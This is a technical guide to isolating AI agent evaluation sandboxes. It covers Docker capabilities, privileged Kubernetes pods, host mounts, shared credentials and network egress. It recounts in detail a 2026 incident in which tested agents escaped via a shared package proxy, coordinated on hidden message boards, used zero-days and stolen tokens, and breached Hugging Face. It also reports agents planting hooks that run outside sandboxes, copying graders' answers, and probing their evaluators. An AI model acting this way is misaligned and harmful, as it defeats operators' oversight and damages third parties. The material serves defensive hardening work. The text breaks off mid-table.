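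Docker documents an alternative to the `--privileged` flag for tasks that mount a file system. Its example uses FUSE, a Linux feature that lets an ordinary program supply a file system, such as one that shows files from a remote server. The mount needs both CAP_SYS_ADMIN and access to the FUSE device. Granting only these two withholds the host's other devices, but CAP_SYS_ADMIN is still the broadest capability. Where possible, the operator should mount the file system before the run and give the container only the resulting directory, or have the task use a tool that reads a disk image without mounting it.

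Narrower grants work well for network exercises. A container can capture packets on its own interface with the default CAP_NET_RAW. To change its own interfaces or firewall, it needs CAP_NET_ADMIN, which Docker recommends in place of the privileged flag. An agent that has to watch a target's traffic can share the target container's network namespace instead of the host's. Many operators keep CAP_NET_RAW only so that the `ping` command works. According to Datadog Security Labs' *container security fundamentals part 3*, this is largely unnecessary now because Docker has enabled a kernel setting since 2020 that lets `ping` run without it.

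Debugging often needs no extra privileges, since a debugger can usually trace a program it started. The agent may need CAP_SYS_PTRACE to attach to other users' processes, which is reasonably safe while the container keeps its own process namespace. If the program being debugged runs in another container, the two containers can share a process namespace without joining the host's.

Performance tools can use CAP_PERFMON and CAP_BPF instead of CAP_SYS_ADMIN for much of their work, and operators may assume these capabilities are safe because they are newer and narrower. Together, they let a process load tracing programs that can read arbitrary kernel memory, which can contain data from the host and every other container. An agent with both capabilities therefore still needs its own kernel.

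The same is true of kernel exercises, in which the agent loads a module or exploits a kernel flaw. No grant of capabilities can make these exercises safe on a shared kernel, because their purpose is to control the kernel. Marchand and colleagues run such tasks in virtual machines, and some of the agents' attempts crashed the whole machine. On a shared host, such a crash would have ended every other run.

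If a task needs only one hardware device, Docker can give the container access to that device alone and make the access read-only, whereas the privileged flag grants access to all of the host's devices. Granting a single device can still be dangerous, because write access to the host's main disk is enough to take over the machine.

### Privileged pods in Kubernetes

Kubernetes runs containers in pods, which are groups of one or more containers that share a network. A pod's specification allows the same dangerous settings as Docker. Its security context sets the user, the capabilities to add or drop, and whether a container is privileged. Other fields let the pod share the host's process or network namespace.

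Docker applies its system-call filter to ordinary containers by default, but Kubernetes leaves the filter off unless the configuration of the pod or its node (the machine it runs on) enables it. An evaluation moved from Docker to Kubernetes can therefore lose a layer of protection even though nobody asked for more privileges.

Kubernetes publishes three sets of rules for pods, the Pod Security Standards:

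| Level | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Privileged | Everything |
| Baseline | Ordinary pods; it forbids privileged containers, host namespaces, host path mounts and capabilities beyond the usual defaults |
| Restricted | Only pods that run as a non-root user, use a system-call filter and drop every capability, with one exception for low-numbered network ports |

The Baseline level of the Kubernetes Pod Security Standards suits most agent sandboxes because it lets the agent run as root in its container and install software. The Restricted level is safer but breaks tasks that expect root. Kubernetes enforces neither unless the operator sets a level for the Kubernetes namespace (a grouping of resources in the cluster, unrelated to kernel namespaces) or a default for the whole cluster.

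Kubernetes' usual permission system, role-based access control, decides whether an account may perform an action on a type of object, such as creating pods, but it does not examine the pod's specification. Unless a separate check rejects the request, an account that can create an ordinary pod can also create a privileged one with the node's disk attached. Without such a check, permission to create pods amounts to root access on any node where the new pod can run. Permission to create a job or a deployment has the same effect, because Kubernetes creates the pods for them.

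Marchand and colleagues built one of their tasks around this weakness. The agent starts in a pod whose service account may create other pods and run commands in them. Its own container needs no unusual capabilities, because the agent can create a privileged pod and work from there. They estimate that a professional would need about ten minutes to complete the task. During a 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, agents also created a privileged pod in its cluster.

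Evaluation clusters are especially exposed because the harness needs permission to create pods in order to start sandboxes. The sandboxes almost never need that permission. Kubernetes places a service-account token in each pod by default, so the operator should turn that off for sandboxes and keep the harness's account separate. The operator should also enforce at least the Baseline level on the sandboxes' namespace. An agent that obtains the harness's token then cannot create a privileged pod unless the token also lets it change the namespace's security level or create pods in a less protected namespace.

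## Host directories mounted into the container

A container has its own directory tree, which normally leaves out the host's files. A host path mount, which Docker calls a bind mount, makes a host file or directory appear at a chosen place in that tree. The agent and the host then work on the same files, not copies, so each immediately sees the other's changes. According to Docker's *Bind mounts*, these mounts are writable by default, so a process in a container can change or delete important system files on the host.

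The container's other restrictions do little to protect a mounted directory. The system-call filter has to allow opening, reading and writing files, since almost every program does all three. Ordinary file permissions still apply, but root in a default Docker container can bypass them because it has CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE.

On hosts that use SELinux, the kernel may refuse a container access to a mounted directory if the directory's security label does not match the container's. Docker has a mount option that changes the label on the host's directory, and an operator whose container is refused access will probably add it. Docker urges "extreme caution" with this option, because relabelling a system directory such as `/usr` for one container's private use makes the host inoperable.

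### Reading, writing and read-only mounts

An agent can do harm just by reading a mounted directory, which a read-only mount still allows. A home directory may contain SSH keys or cloud passwords, and a task directory may contain the reference solution.

If the mount is writable, the agent can also change a file that programs on the host later run or take settings from, such as a start-up script, a scheduled job or the harness's configuration. Those programs run outside the container, so the agent's changes take effect with their privileges.

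A writable mount can also damage other runs. Suppose fifty sandboxes share a package cache, and one agent replaces a library in it to get its own task working. Every later run that installs the library from the cache gets the altered copy. Those runs still finish and receive scores, so the operator may not notice that the scores come from a changed environment.

A read-only mount prevents both kinds of damage by writing, with some gaps:

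- **Nested mounts:** another file system, such as a network share, may be attached below the mounted directory. Docker tries to make it read-only too, but can do so only on Linux 5.12 or later. According to Kubernetes' *Volumes*, Kubernetes leaves it writable unless the operator sets a separate recursive option. The option's strict value causes a failure if the system cannot comply, while the lenient value falls back to a writable nested mount.
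- **Other containers:** the setting applies to one container's view of the directory. Another container may have the same directory mounted as writable.
- **Docker services:** Docker ignores the short `:ro` option on bind mounts for services, which are containers that it manages as a group.
- **Sockets:** a Docker socket is itself a mounted file, and an agent can send requests through it even when the mount is read-only.

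Standard configuration checks catch only some dangerous mounts. Datadog's *Sensitive host system directories should not be mounted on containers* implements a rule from the CIS Docker benchmark, a widely used security checklist. The rule lists eight locations, including the top-level directory, `/etc` and `/usr`, so it would not flag a mounted folder of answer files or a developer's project.

### Files that a trusted program runs later

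An agent can affect the host without leaving its sandbox. It writes a file in a shared workspace, which it has permission to do. Later, a trusted program outside the sandbox opens the workspace and runs the file or follows its settings.

Pillar Security's July 2026 series, *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, is the fullest account of this pattern. It covers seven findings in four coding agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex CLI, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Most of the sandboxes did not use containers, but the project folder worked like a writable mount because the agent could change it and programs outside the sandbox used it. Cohen and colleagues trace the problem to the belief that an agent cannot affect the host if it can write only inside the project.

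Five of the seven findings follow the pattern. The other two concern the Docker socket and a macOS sandbox profile for Antigravity that allowed everything it did not specifically block.

The longest delay occurred in Antigravity, a code editor with a built-in agent. Lisichkin (2026) explains in *A time bomb in .vscode* that the editor can run a task automatically when someone opens a project folder. Antigravity's file-writing tools blocked the agent from changing several sensitive configuration files but not the one that defines these tasks. The agent could therefore define a task and turn on automatic execution. The task ran with the user's full privileges when the user next restarted the editor and reopened the project.

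Cursor's bundled Python extension routinely searches for virtual environments, which are folders with their own copy of the Python interpreter, and runs each interpreter to learn its version. The extension runs outside the sandbox, but the agent could replace the interpreter, so a search would run the agent's replacement outside the sandbox. Lisichkin (2026) found in *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it* that blocking the usual folder names would not have helped, because the search recognises an environment by the files in it, whatever the folder is called.

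Cursor also accepted hooks written in the format of Anthropic's Claude Code. Hooks are commands that run at set points in an agent's work. Cohen (2026) showed in *The hook was already in the workspace* that the agent could write such a hook itself, and that Cursor then ran the command outside the sandbox when the agent's turn ended, without asking the user. Cohen suggests that developers overlook files like the one holding this hook because they guard their own product's configuration folder and treat support for another product's format as harmless.

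Miner (2026), in *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran*, summarises all seven findings. The five that fit the pattern are:

| Product | What the agent wrote | What acted on it later | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A hook in Claude Code's format | Cursor's hook engine | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | A Git folder under an unusual name | Cursor's Git extension | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
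| Cursor | A replacement Python interpreter | The bundled Python extension | Fixed in version 3.1.2 |
| Codex CLI | A Git setting, through a command that needed no approval | The next Git comparison | Fixed in version 0.95.0, with a bounty for a high-severity bug |
| Antigravity | An automatic editor task | The editor's task runner | Accepted as valid but downgraded; no fix listed |

The vendors disagreed more about the Docker socket. Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid vulnerabilities but downgraded them. It considered them difficult to exploit because an attacker would need to deceive the user or get them to trust a repository containing hidden instructions.

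Google's point about difficulty is reasonable. In the hook, Python and task demonstrations, the researchers told the agent directly what to write, and they did not measure how often an agent would follow the same instructions hidden in a README. But coding agents routinely read other people's text, and users routinely reopen projects. An agent might also write an automatic task for an innocent reason, such as a request to automate the build. The command would still run outside the sandbox, possibly without the user's approval.

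Editors trusted project files before agents could write them. Check Point Research's *RCE and API Token Exfiltration Through Claude Code Project Files* describes a hook supplied by a repository's author, not by the agent. Claude Code ran the hook without a separate warning after the user accepted a general prompt about the project. A developer can decide not to open a stranger's repository, but a file added by an agent appears in a project the developer already trusts.

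Evaluations have the same weakness wherever a person or program handles the agent's files on the host. An engineer may open a failed run's workspace in an editor to investigate. The harness may run Git in the source tree to extract the agent's changes, or a scorer may run the project's tests, which load configuration and code from the project. Someone watching only the agent's commands would see it write a file but might miss the resulting execution on the host, which can happen after the container is gone.

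### Why evaluations mount host directories

Docker recommends bind mounts for sharing source code with a container and for keeping files that a container generates. Evaluations need to share files with containers and to keep result logs after a container is gone. Datasets can be too large to copy into hundreds of sandboxes, and a shared package cache saves each run from downloading the same software. Task authors mount source trees so that they can edit a task without rebuilding its image, and grader files because a scorer running in the container needs them.

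Of the mounted files, only logs and working files normally need to be writable, and the agent rarely needs the logs. The risk comes mostly from mounting a whole directory so that one line of configuration works for every task.

A source tree's Git history can also contain answers. NIST reports that agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, searched the repository's Git history and found information about the code's future state. Copying the tree instead of mounting it would have prevented this only if the copy left out the later history.

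### A task directory that includes the answers

In one task on the hub of Harbor, a framework for agent evaluations, an agent judges another agent's run. It receives a record of the run in one file, `trace.txt`, and must decide whether the run involved two kinds of cheating or a refusal. It writes its verdict to `prediction.json`. A scorer compares the verdict with `ground_truth.json`, which is in a `tests` folder beside the instructions.

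Suppose another harness ran this task by mounting the entire task directory in the container. An agent that lists its working directory, as agents usually do first, would see the `tests` folder. It could copy the three correct labels into its prediction without reading the record and get a perfect score. If the mount were writable, the agent could change the correct labels to match its own verdict, and the altered file would also affect the next model's score. A read-only mount would prevent such changes, but the agent could still copy the answers.

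In a narrower layout, the harness copies only the instructions and `trace.txt` into the container. When the agent finishes, the harness stops the container, copies out `prediction.json` and compares it with the answers, which never left the host. The harness should treat the prediction as untrusted data by checking its size, rejecting it if it is a link to another file, and reading the three labels without executing anything.

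A similar exposure happened through an upload instead of a mount on the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity Update*, a company called QuantFlow submitted an agent, Pilot, whose setup uploaded each task's `tests` folder. QuantFlow said this was an accident left over from its automated testing code, which is plausible because developers have good reason to upload the tests while they build an agent. The results were invalid even if the upload was accidental, and Terminal-Bench removed the entry and invited the company to resubmit.

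### The Kubernetes hostPath volume

In Kubernetes, a hostPath volume mounts a file or directory from the node into a pod. The Kubernetes documentation recommends avoiding hostPath volumes where possible. Even a read-only hostPath volume can expose the container-runtime socket or the credentials of the kubelet, the program that manages the node's pods. An agent could use either to escape the container or to attack other parts of the cluster.

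Kubernetes warns that limiting pods to certain host directories is effective only when the mounts are also read-only. In an example from *Dangers of HostPath PersistentVolumes* (Leadford, 2020), a container with write access to the node's log directory could replace its own log with a link to a protected file elsewhere on the node. When someone asked for the pod's logs, the node would follow the link and read the protected file. Leadford calls the example somewhat contrived, but a harness that collects logs from a shared directory could follow such a link in the same way.

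hostPath volumes also cause problems without any attack. Identical pods may behave differently on different nodes because the nodes hold different files, which makes evaluation results harder to reproduce. Kubernetes does not count the space a pod uses in a hostPath volume as temporary storage either, so an agent that writes too much can fill the node's disk.

Nirmata's *Disallow Host Path* shows that the Baseline level bans hostPath volumes by requiring one field in the pod's specification to be empty. But a pod can also reach a host directory through a PersistentVolume, a separate storage object that the pod refers to through a claim. In 2020, Leadford found that the policy system of the time did not check these objects for read-only access. Kubernetes has since replaced that system, but checking the pod's field still cannot detect a host directory mounted through a claim. Operators should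 therefore also control who may create PersistentVolumes.

Some system software, such as a program that collects the node's logs, needs a hostPath, but an agent's sandbox almost never does. When one is needed, Google Cloud recommends mounting the most specific directory possible.

### Moving files without a shared directory

Copying is the simplest replacement for a mount. The harness copies the inputs in before the agent starts and copies named result files out after it stops. The agent never has a live connection to a host directory, and only the named files reach the host. Copying out a whole project is less safe, because any hooks or automatic tasks in it are copied too. An engineer who needs to inspect the project should open it inside another sandbox.

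Runs that produce many files can each have their own volume. Docker can create one in its own storage area, and Kubernetes offers emptyDir, a volume that starts empty and is deleted with the pod. Other runs cannot alter a run's volume unless the operator attaches it to them. The operator should set a size limit on an emptyDir because Kubernetes sets none by default.

Read-only mounts suit large datasets, provided the directory contains no answers or credentials. Kubernetes can also mount the contents of a container image, always read-only, which avoids using a directory on the node. A shared package cache can also be mounted read-only if a trusted job fills it before the runs and each agent writes new packages to its own volume.

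Graders and answer files should stay outside the agent's container. If the scorer has to run the agent's code, the harness should copy that code into a fresh container with the tests and run both there. Running the tests on the host would hide the answers from the agent but would run the agent's code with the harness's privileges.

Coding agents on a developer's machine are harder to protect, because the developer wants the agent's changes to appear in the project at once. Cursor and Antigravity both had rules about which files the agent could write, but the researchers found files that the rules missed. Lisichkin argues that a list of permitted files would be stricter but would disrupt ordinary work, and prefers that editors stop running agent-written configuration automatically. Cohen proposes running hooks under the same restrictions as the agent's own commands. That seems the stronger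 remedy where it is practical, because nobody has to recognise a dangerous file. Tools that must run outside the sandbox should need the user's approval first, and the approval request should show the command and the file it came from.

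## Shared credentials and shared internal services

Two sandboxes with no files in common can still be connected through a password or server that both use. A credential is data, such as a password, an API key or a token, that a program presents to prove it may use a service. Most services accept whoever presents a valid credential, so an agent that finds one in its sandbox can usually do anything on that service that the credential's owner could.

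### How credentials end up in a sandbox

Operators usually put a credential in a sandbox for a program other than the agent, such as a package installer. Because the agent works in the same container, it can read the credential too.

- **Environment variables** are named values that a process receives at start-up and passes on to the programs it launches. Operators often use them for API keys. The agent's shell inherits them, and so does every command the agent runs.
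- **Configuration files** tell programs which servers to use and how to log in. A package installer may need a user name and password for an internal package server, for instance.
- **Cloud metadata services** answer queries about a rented virtual machine at a fixed internal address. The answers often include a temporary credential for other services in the same cloud account. A container that can reach the address may get the credential of the machine underneath it.
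- **Kubernetes service-account tokens**, which pods receive by default, give an agent whatever permissions the account behind them has.
- **Default passwords** do not have to be stored in the sandbox, because an agent can guess them. The default SSH logins that Marchand and colleagues found in their own benchmark were a weakness of this kind.

Credentials also turn up where nobody put them deliberately, such as in a log or in a cache that an earlier run wrote to.

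### What a shared credential removes

Suppose an operator gives a thousand runs the same login for a package server. Each container still has its own processes and files, but if the login allows uploads, one agent can leave a file on the server that the other 999 can read. The runs and their scores are then no longer independent.

When a thousand runs share one login, the server's log records them all as one user. To find out which agent uploaded a file, the operator has to compare the log with network addresses or with the agents' transcripts. Cancelling the login to shut out one agent would stop all the other runs too. A shared login also tends to carry more permissions than any single run needs, because it has to work for every task.

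### The package proxy in OpenAI's sandboxes

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report traces the incident to a package server that many sandboxes shared.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must turn a flaw in a program into a working attack and recover a hidden flag. Most ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full ability.

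These sandboxes had no direct internet access. They installed software through Artifactory, a JFrog package proxy that OpenAI ran on its own infrastructure and that did have internet access. By design, many sandboxes logged in to Artifactory with the same credential, so its storage connected them to each other.

### Notes in May and administrator access in June

On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive files it could not reach. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them. The attempt failed but left a file on the server. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database file reasoned that another agent might have it, and left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From 13 May, other agents that were probing Artifactory found notes like this one and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board.

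The agents built the board using the credential that OpenAI had given them for installing packages, and Artifactory stored and returned files as designed. They did not need a vulnerability, so a scan for unpatched software would not have revealed the problem.

By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory that let them send internet requests through the server. They did this partly by using information from the board. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity around that time, but the training and evaluations continued.

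On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory's login system to turn the shared credential into an administrator's. They created administrator accounts and, within three days, were running their own commands on the server. Their activity overloaded Artifactory, which went down late on 4 July.

OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July and revoked the agents' credentials. By the next day it had brought up a rebuilt server, removed the shared credential from new sandboxes, blocked the vulnerable paths and restricted the kinds of requests agents could send. The rebuild also erased the message board. OpenAI reported the login flaw to JFrog on 6 July and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

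These repairs dealt with the shared credential and the flaws OpenAI knew about. But the sandboxes still shared one server, which stored some of what the agents sent it and could itself reach the internet.

### The second message board

On 6 July, the rebuilt server rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the server came online, an agent used it to open a public bug-tracking page.

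Later that day, an agent discovered that it could create directories in Artifactory's cache without logging in. Agents began to write messages as directory names, which other agents could read by listing the cache. They later developed conventions for addressing messages to particular agents and for sharing files.

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour independently. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents were on the new board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Between 8 and 13 July, the agents on the board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. These figures are approximate because the investigators relied on AI agents for much of the analysis and caught some making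 errors.

According to METR, removing the shared credential did not separate the runs because agents could still post with the minimal permissions needed to install packages. METR understands that Artifactory was not designed to stop its users from communicating. Even before anyone posted a message, an agent could see traces of other agents' package installations in the cache. Agents also found other ways to communicate through the server, such as asking it for web pages with invented names, which it stored for others to see.

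Many of the agents turned to Artifactory because they could not solve their tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had not been solved by any of the company's models before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task may still be solvable, but ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. METR points out that a task with such a target leads an agent to look for other versions of the software or for published solutions, and therefore to the package server.

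If the task had been fixable, fewer agents would probably have searched for the security holes in Artifactory, and for less time, but all of the holes would still have been there.

### Root on the virtual machine and the route to the internet

On 9 July, an agent obtained root on the virtual machine that contained its sandbox. A second agent did the same independently that night and then tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, so the agent got out by exploiting Artifactory.

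The firewall worked even against an agent with root on the machine, because its rules were enforced somewhere the agent did not control. But the rules had to allow traffic to the package server, and an agent could reach the internet through that server without leaving its container. A stronger container would therefore not have kept the agents off the internet.

The agents also tried to use the package server against other sandboxes. On 9 July, they exploited another previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to store their own container image under a trusted image's name. Any sandbox that later requested the trusted image could have received and run the agents' version. OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

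Once online, the agents collected resources that other people had left exposed. One was an application on Modal, a cloud computing service, where a customer was running CyberGym, a test similar to ExploitGym. The application required no login, and the agents gained control of the customer's container but not of Modal's platform. They used the container to relay traffic and run programs with fewer restrictions than Artifactory imposed. They also found a leaked login for a storage account at a company that OpenAI does not name, and within 45 minutes they were storing files there.

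### From leaked tokens to Hugging Face's clusters

The agents suspected Hugging Face might have solutions to their tasks. Many had already found the correct flag by improper means, but believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset. Users had exposed them by mistake. The tokens allowed the agent to upload files, and it posted the tokens on the message board.

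On 11 July, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited an unknown flaw in Hugging Face's software and made one of the company's servers return its environment variables, which included credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. The server returned them at 04:38 UTC, and they were on the message board by 05:04.

That afternoon, agents used another unknown flaw to run commands on one of the servers, which Hugging Face calls workers. They eventually ran code on 41 workers, where they collected Kubernetes service-account tokens and took temporary cloud credentials from the metadata service. The agents used one worker's token to read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's Kubernetes clusters. They used that secret to list about 54 destinations and get what OpenAI calls "administrator-equivalent" access to one cluster. At that point, the access let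 them view the cluster's contents but not change them.

The agents also got root on at least one production machine. Early on 12 July, in another connected cluster, they created a privileged pod with access to its host's network, processes and files. They had gone from running code in one pod to having administrative and host-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

The agents used other stolen credentials to reach systems outside the clusters. They used a key for Hugging Face's private network to connect the container on Modal to that network, which got them past the network restrictions on the company's source code. They downloaded four private repositories. One agent proposed a change to a private repository, but it was never merged.

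Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, reports unauthorised access to internal datasets and service credentials but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible only on 20 July, after an alert about its own systems led investigators to files that contained Hugging Face credentials.

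### Stolen keys in the cache

The agents had also returned to OpenAI's systems. On 13 July, they exploited another unknown flaw in Artifactory, stole the key it uses to sign login tokens, and used it to make themselves an administrator token.

Six days later, agents in a separate evaluation, running on a different model, found the stolen key material in a part of the cache that anyone could read without logging in. They decrypted the key and made a new administrator token. These agents did not have to repeat the earlier exploit because the first group had left everything the second group needed on a server that both evaluations used.

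Also on 19 July, agents used an already public Linux kernel flaw to escape from one of Artifactory's own containers to the host machine. They gained administrator access to an OpenAI Kubernetes cluster and created a privileged pod there. They used tokens found on the compromised machine to read 956 secrets from the company's central store. OpenAI says these actions were not part of the route to Hugging Face.

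In the first hours of 20 July, staff cleaning up the shared server disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

### Misconfiguration, zero-day or third-party exposure

Several steps in the incident relied on zero-days that the models found, but others needed only access that someone had left open. Willison (2026) notes that the release notes for a repaired version of Artifactory list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. Companies and reporters have mostly described the incident as a case of AI finding zero-days. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model*, for example, says that the models discovered and chained vulnerabilities to escape.

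| Step | Main cause | What contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Notes in Artifactory, May | Misconfiguration | One credential and one store for many runs |
| Administrator access, 26 June | Zero-day | The shared credential, which the exploit used as its starting point |
| Second message board, 8 July | Misconfiguration | A shared cache in which agents could create directories without logging in |
| Root on the parent virtual machine, 9 July | Not stated by OpenAI | |
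| Internet access through Artifactory, July | Zero-day | A server that could contact addresses other than package registries |
| Control of the container on Modal, 9 July | Third-party exposure | An application that required no login |
| Entry to Hugging Face, 10 July | Third-party exposure | Tokens that users had published by mistake |
| Code on 41 workers, 11–12 July | Zero-days in Hugging Face's software | The leaked tokens, which allowed uploads |
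| Cluster access and the privileged pod, 11–12 July | Probably misconfiguration at Hugging Face | Credentials on the workers with more power than the workers needed |

The agents relied on zero-days to leave OpenAI's network and to run code at Hugging Face. Misconfigurations let them pool their work and probably account for most of their spread once they were inside. Third-party exposure gave them a way into Hugging Face, although agents this capable might have found another.

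Better handling of credentials alone would not have stopped the agents from reaching the internet. They did so on 8 July, after OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new sandboxes and about 16 hours before anyone wrote to the new board. A separate credential for each run would have identified the run responsible for the June takeover, but it might not have prevented the takeover, since the exploit needed a valid login and an agent's own would probably have worked.

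Without the board, though, the attack would probably have been much smaller. The agent that found the 14 tokens gave them to hundreds of others, which could try different methods at the same time and build on whatever worked. An isolated agent would have had to find the tokens, develop the exploits and explore the clusters within its own run.

The zero-day in Artifactory also did more damage than it had to. A package server only needs to contact a short list of registries. If OpenAI had used a separate firewall to restrict the server to that list, the flaw would not have given agents direct access to a bug tracker, Modal or most of the internet. OpenAI could have done this without knowing about the flaw.

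### What a sandboxed agent can learn about its operators

Shared services can reveal information to an agent even if it doesn't take over any system. UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The researchers placed it in a sandbox on their research platform, blocked outside network access except through internal proxies to language models, and asked it to find out how and why they had deployed it.

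| What the agent worked out | Trace it used |
|---|---|
| The name of the organisation | Domain names in the network configuration and in TLS certificates, which servers present to prove their identity |
| The full name of a staff member | A user name in the container's DNS settings |
| The cloud provider and the hardware | Hardware identifiers and system version strings |
| How the platform routes and authenticates calls to models | The agent's own configuration files |
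| A timeline of the institute's research | The names of more than a thousand fine-tuned models, returned by a single API call |

Someone planning an attack would want to know most of these, although none is a password and the agent did not escape from its container. The list of models is the clearest example of an overly broad permission, because an agent that needs one model has no reason to see the names of a thousand others.

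The researchers tried to harden the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found new ways to recover the same information. At one stage they put a proxy in front of the internal addresses and gave the agent dummy API keys. The agent bypassed the proxy by connecting directly to other services and read the institute's domain name from their certificates.

The researchers had told the agent to investigate, so the experiment shows that the information was accessible but not how often an agent would look for it unprompted. An agent that works out who is testing it may behave differently during the test, or may include internal details in a request to an outside website. AISI doubts that removing every trace of the tester would prevent the change in behavior, because an unusually empty environment can itself suggest a test.

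Operators can remove details that help an attacker by replacing staff names in host names and DNS settings with random identifiers, and by limiting an API's model list to the models a run may use. Hiding an internal address is less useful than making the service behind it refuse unauthorised requests.

### Credentials for one run, held outside the sandbox

The harness should create a new credential for each run and revoke it when the run ends. The service's log then shows which run made each request, and staff can block one agent without stopping the others. This works only if the service refuses requests that carry no credential. OpenAI's agents built their second board through requests that required no login, so there was no account to revoke.

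The credential should expire soon after the run is due to finish. On 9 July, agents got Artifactory to issue them anonymous tokens that were valid for a year, long enough for later runs to reuse. But expiry is a weak defence against a fast agent. Hugging Face's production credentials reached the message board 26 minutes after the server disclosed them, so a token that lasted an hour would still have been valid.

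Narrow permissions do more to limit the damage from a stolen credential. At Hugging Face, a GPT-5.6 Sol agent took a worker's temporary machine credentials, but could use them to read information about only that machine and its pod. Hugging Face's systems refused its requests for wider listings and for secrets. The service-account token that led to the cluster-management tool came from the same group of workers but had much broader permissions. An operator can narrow a credential by asking what a hostile holder could do with it and then removing every permission the task doesn't use.

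The safest credential is one the agent never has. A proxy outside the sandbox can hold the real key and add it to approved requests:

1. A program in the sandbox sends a request with a placeholder or with no key at all.
2. The proxy identifies the run from its network connection and checks whether that run may make the request.
3. The proxy adds the real key and sends the request to a fixed destination.
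4. It removes any copy of the key from the reply before passing the reply back.

The fixed destination and the check on replies matter because a server may repeat a request's contents in its answer. OpenAI lists this among the ways its agents captured credentials. The network rules must also block every path around the proxy, or an agent can bypass it, as OpenClaw did.

Relying on network restrictions to protect keys left in a sandbox, as some operators do, is risky. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA NemoClaw Research Highlights AI Sandbox Exfiltration Risks* reports that API keys and environment variables could leave NVIDIA's agent sandbox through approved channels, including GitHub and the package registry npm.

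A proxy that holds the key does not stop an agent from misusing the access it has been given. If the proxy lets a run delete files from a storage account, the agent can delete them without seeing the key. The proxy also becomes a shared service with keys worth stealing, so it should have few features, no storage that agents can write to, and separate permissions for each run.

For model calls, this takes little extra work, because harnesses such as UK AISI's Inspect already run outside the sandbox. Package servers, databases and cloud storage need the same treatment. The operator should also block the cloud metadata address from sandboxes and replace default passwords before the first run.

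### Installing packages without connecting the runs

The surest way to stop agents from communicating through a package server is to give them no access to one. An operator who knows which packages a task needs can include them in the container image. OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from these sandboxes.

When agents have to choose packages themselves, the operator can provide a fixed collection that a trusted job fills in advance. Because no request changes the collection, agents can't use requests to leave messages in it. They can do this with an ordinary caching proxy, even a read-only one, because it stores a new entry whenever a client requests something it does not have. An agent can write a message by requesting a file with a chosen name, and other agents can read it if they can list the cache or detect which files are already there.

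A separate cache for each run also works, but it means downloading popular packages many times. The operator can reduce these repeated downloads by starting every cache from the same prepared copy. The operator should delete both the cache and the program that serves it at the end of the run, so that an agent cannot leave a note or a stolen key for the next agent.

Auditors can test the separation by trying to leave a harmless marker from one sandbox and looking for it from another that should share nothing with the first. They should try every service the agent can reach, and place the marker in file names, directory names and requests for files that do not exist, among other places. The test needs no exploit, and it would have had a good chance of finding OpenAI's message board in May. Auditors should also list every credential available to the agent's own user and to root, and check what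 each one permits.

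## Unrestricted network egress

An agent in a default Docker container can connect to any address on the internet. Docker gives the container its own network interface and attaches it to a bridge, a virtual switch on the host. The host forwards the container's outgoing packets and replaces the container's private address with its own so that replies can return. Outsiders cannot open a connection to the container unless the operator publishes a port, but Docker does not restrict connections that the agent opens from inside.

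By default, Kubernetes also lets a pod send traffic anywhere. The operator can restrict this with a network policy, a rule that lists the addresses a group of pods may contact. If the cluster's networking software doesn't support network policies, Kubernetes still accepts the policy, but it has no effect.

These defaults suit most software, which has to download updates and call other services. They also make open egress easy to overlook. Someone has to add a privileged flag or a mounted socket to the configuration, but a container may have internet access without anyone configuring it.

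### Telling a model that it is offline

Evaluators often tell the model in the prompt that it has no internet access, which may influence its behavior but doesn't change the firewall rules.

Operators often direct traffic to a filtering proxy by putting the proxy's address in environment variables. Most programs follow these variables, but some ignore them and connect directly, and an agent with a shell can delete them. The filter restricts the agent only if the network also drops all traffic that bypasses the proxy.

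Egress rules have to be enforced on the host or further out, where root in the sandbox cannot change them. This is why OpenAI's firewall worked in July 2026 against an agent with root on its virtual machine. The operator should first block all outbound traffic, then add the exceptions a task needs, and then test the rules by trying to connect to forbidden addresses from inside the sandbox.

A prompt that falsely says the model has no internet access can also do harm, because the model may mistake real systems for part of a simulation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises evaluators to phrase limits as instructions instead of claims about the environment. If the firewall fails, "You do not have internet access" becomes false, but "You should not access the internet" still applies.

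### Five degrees of restriction

| Setting | What the agent can contact | What can still get out |
|---|---|---|
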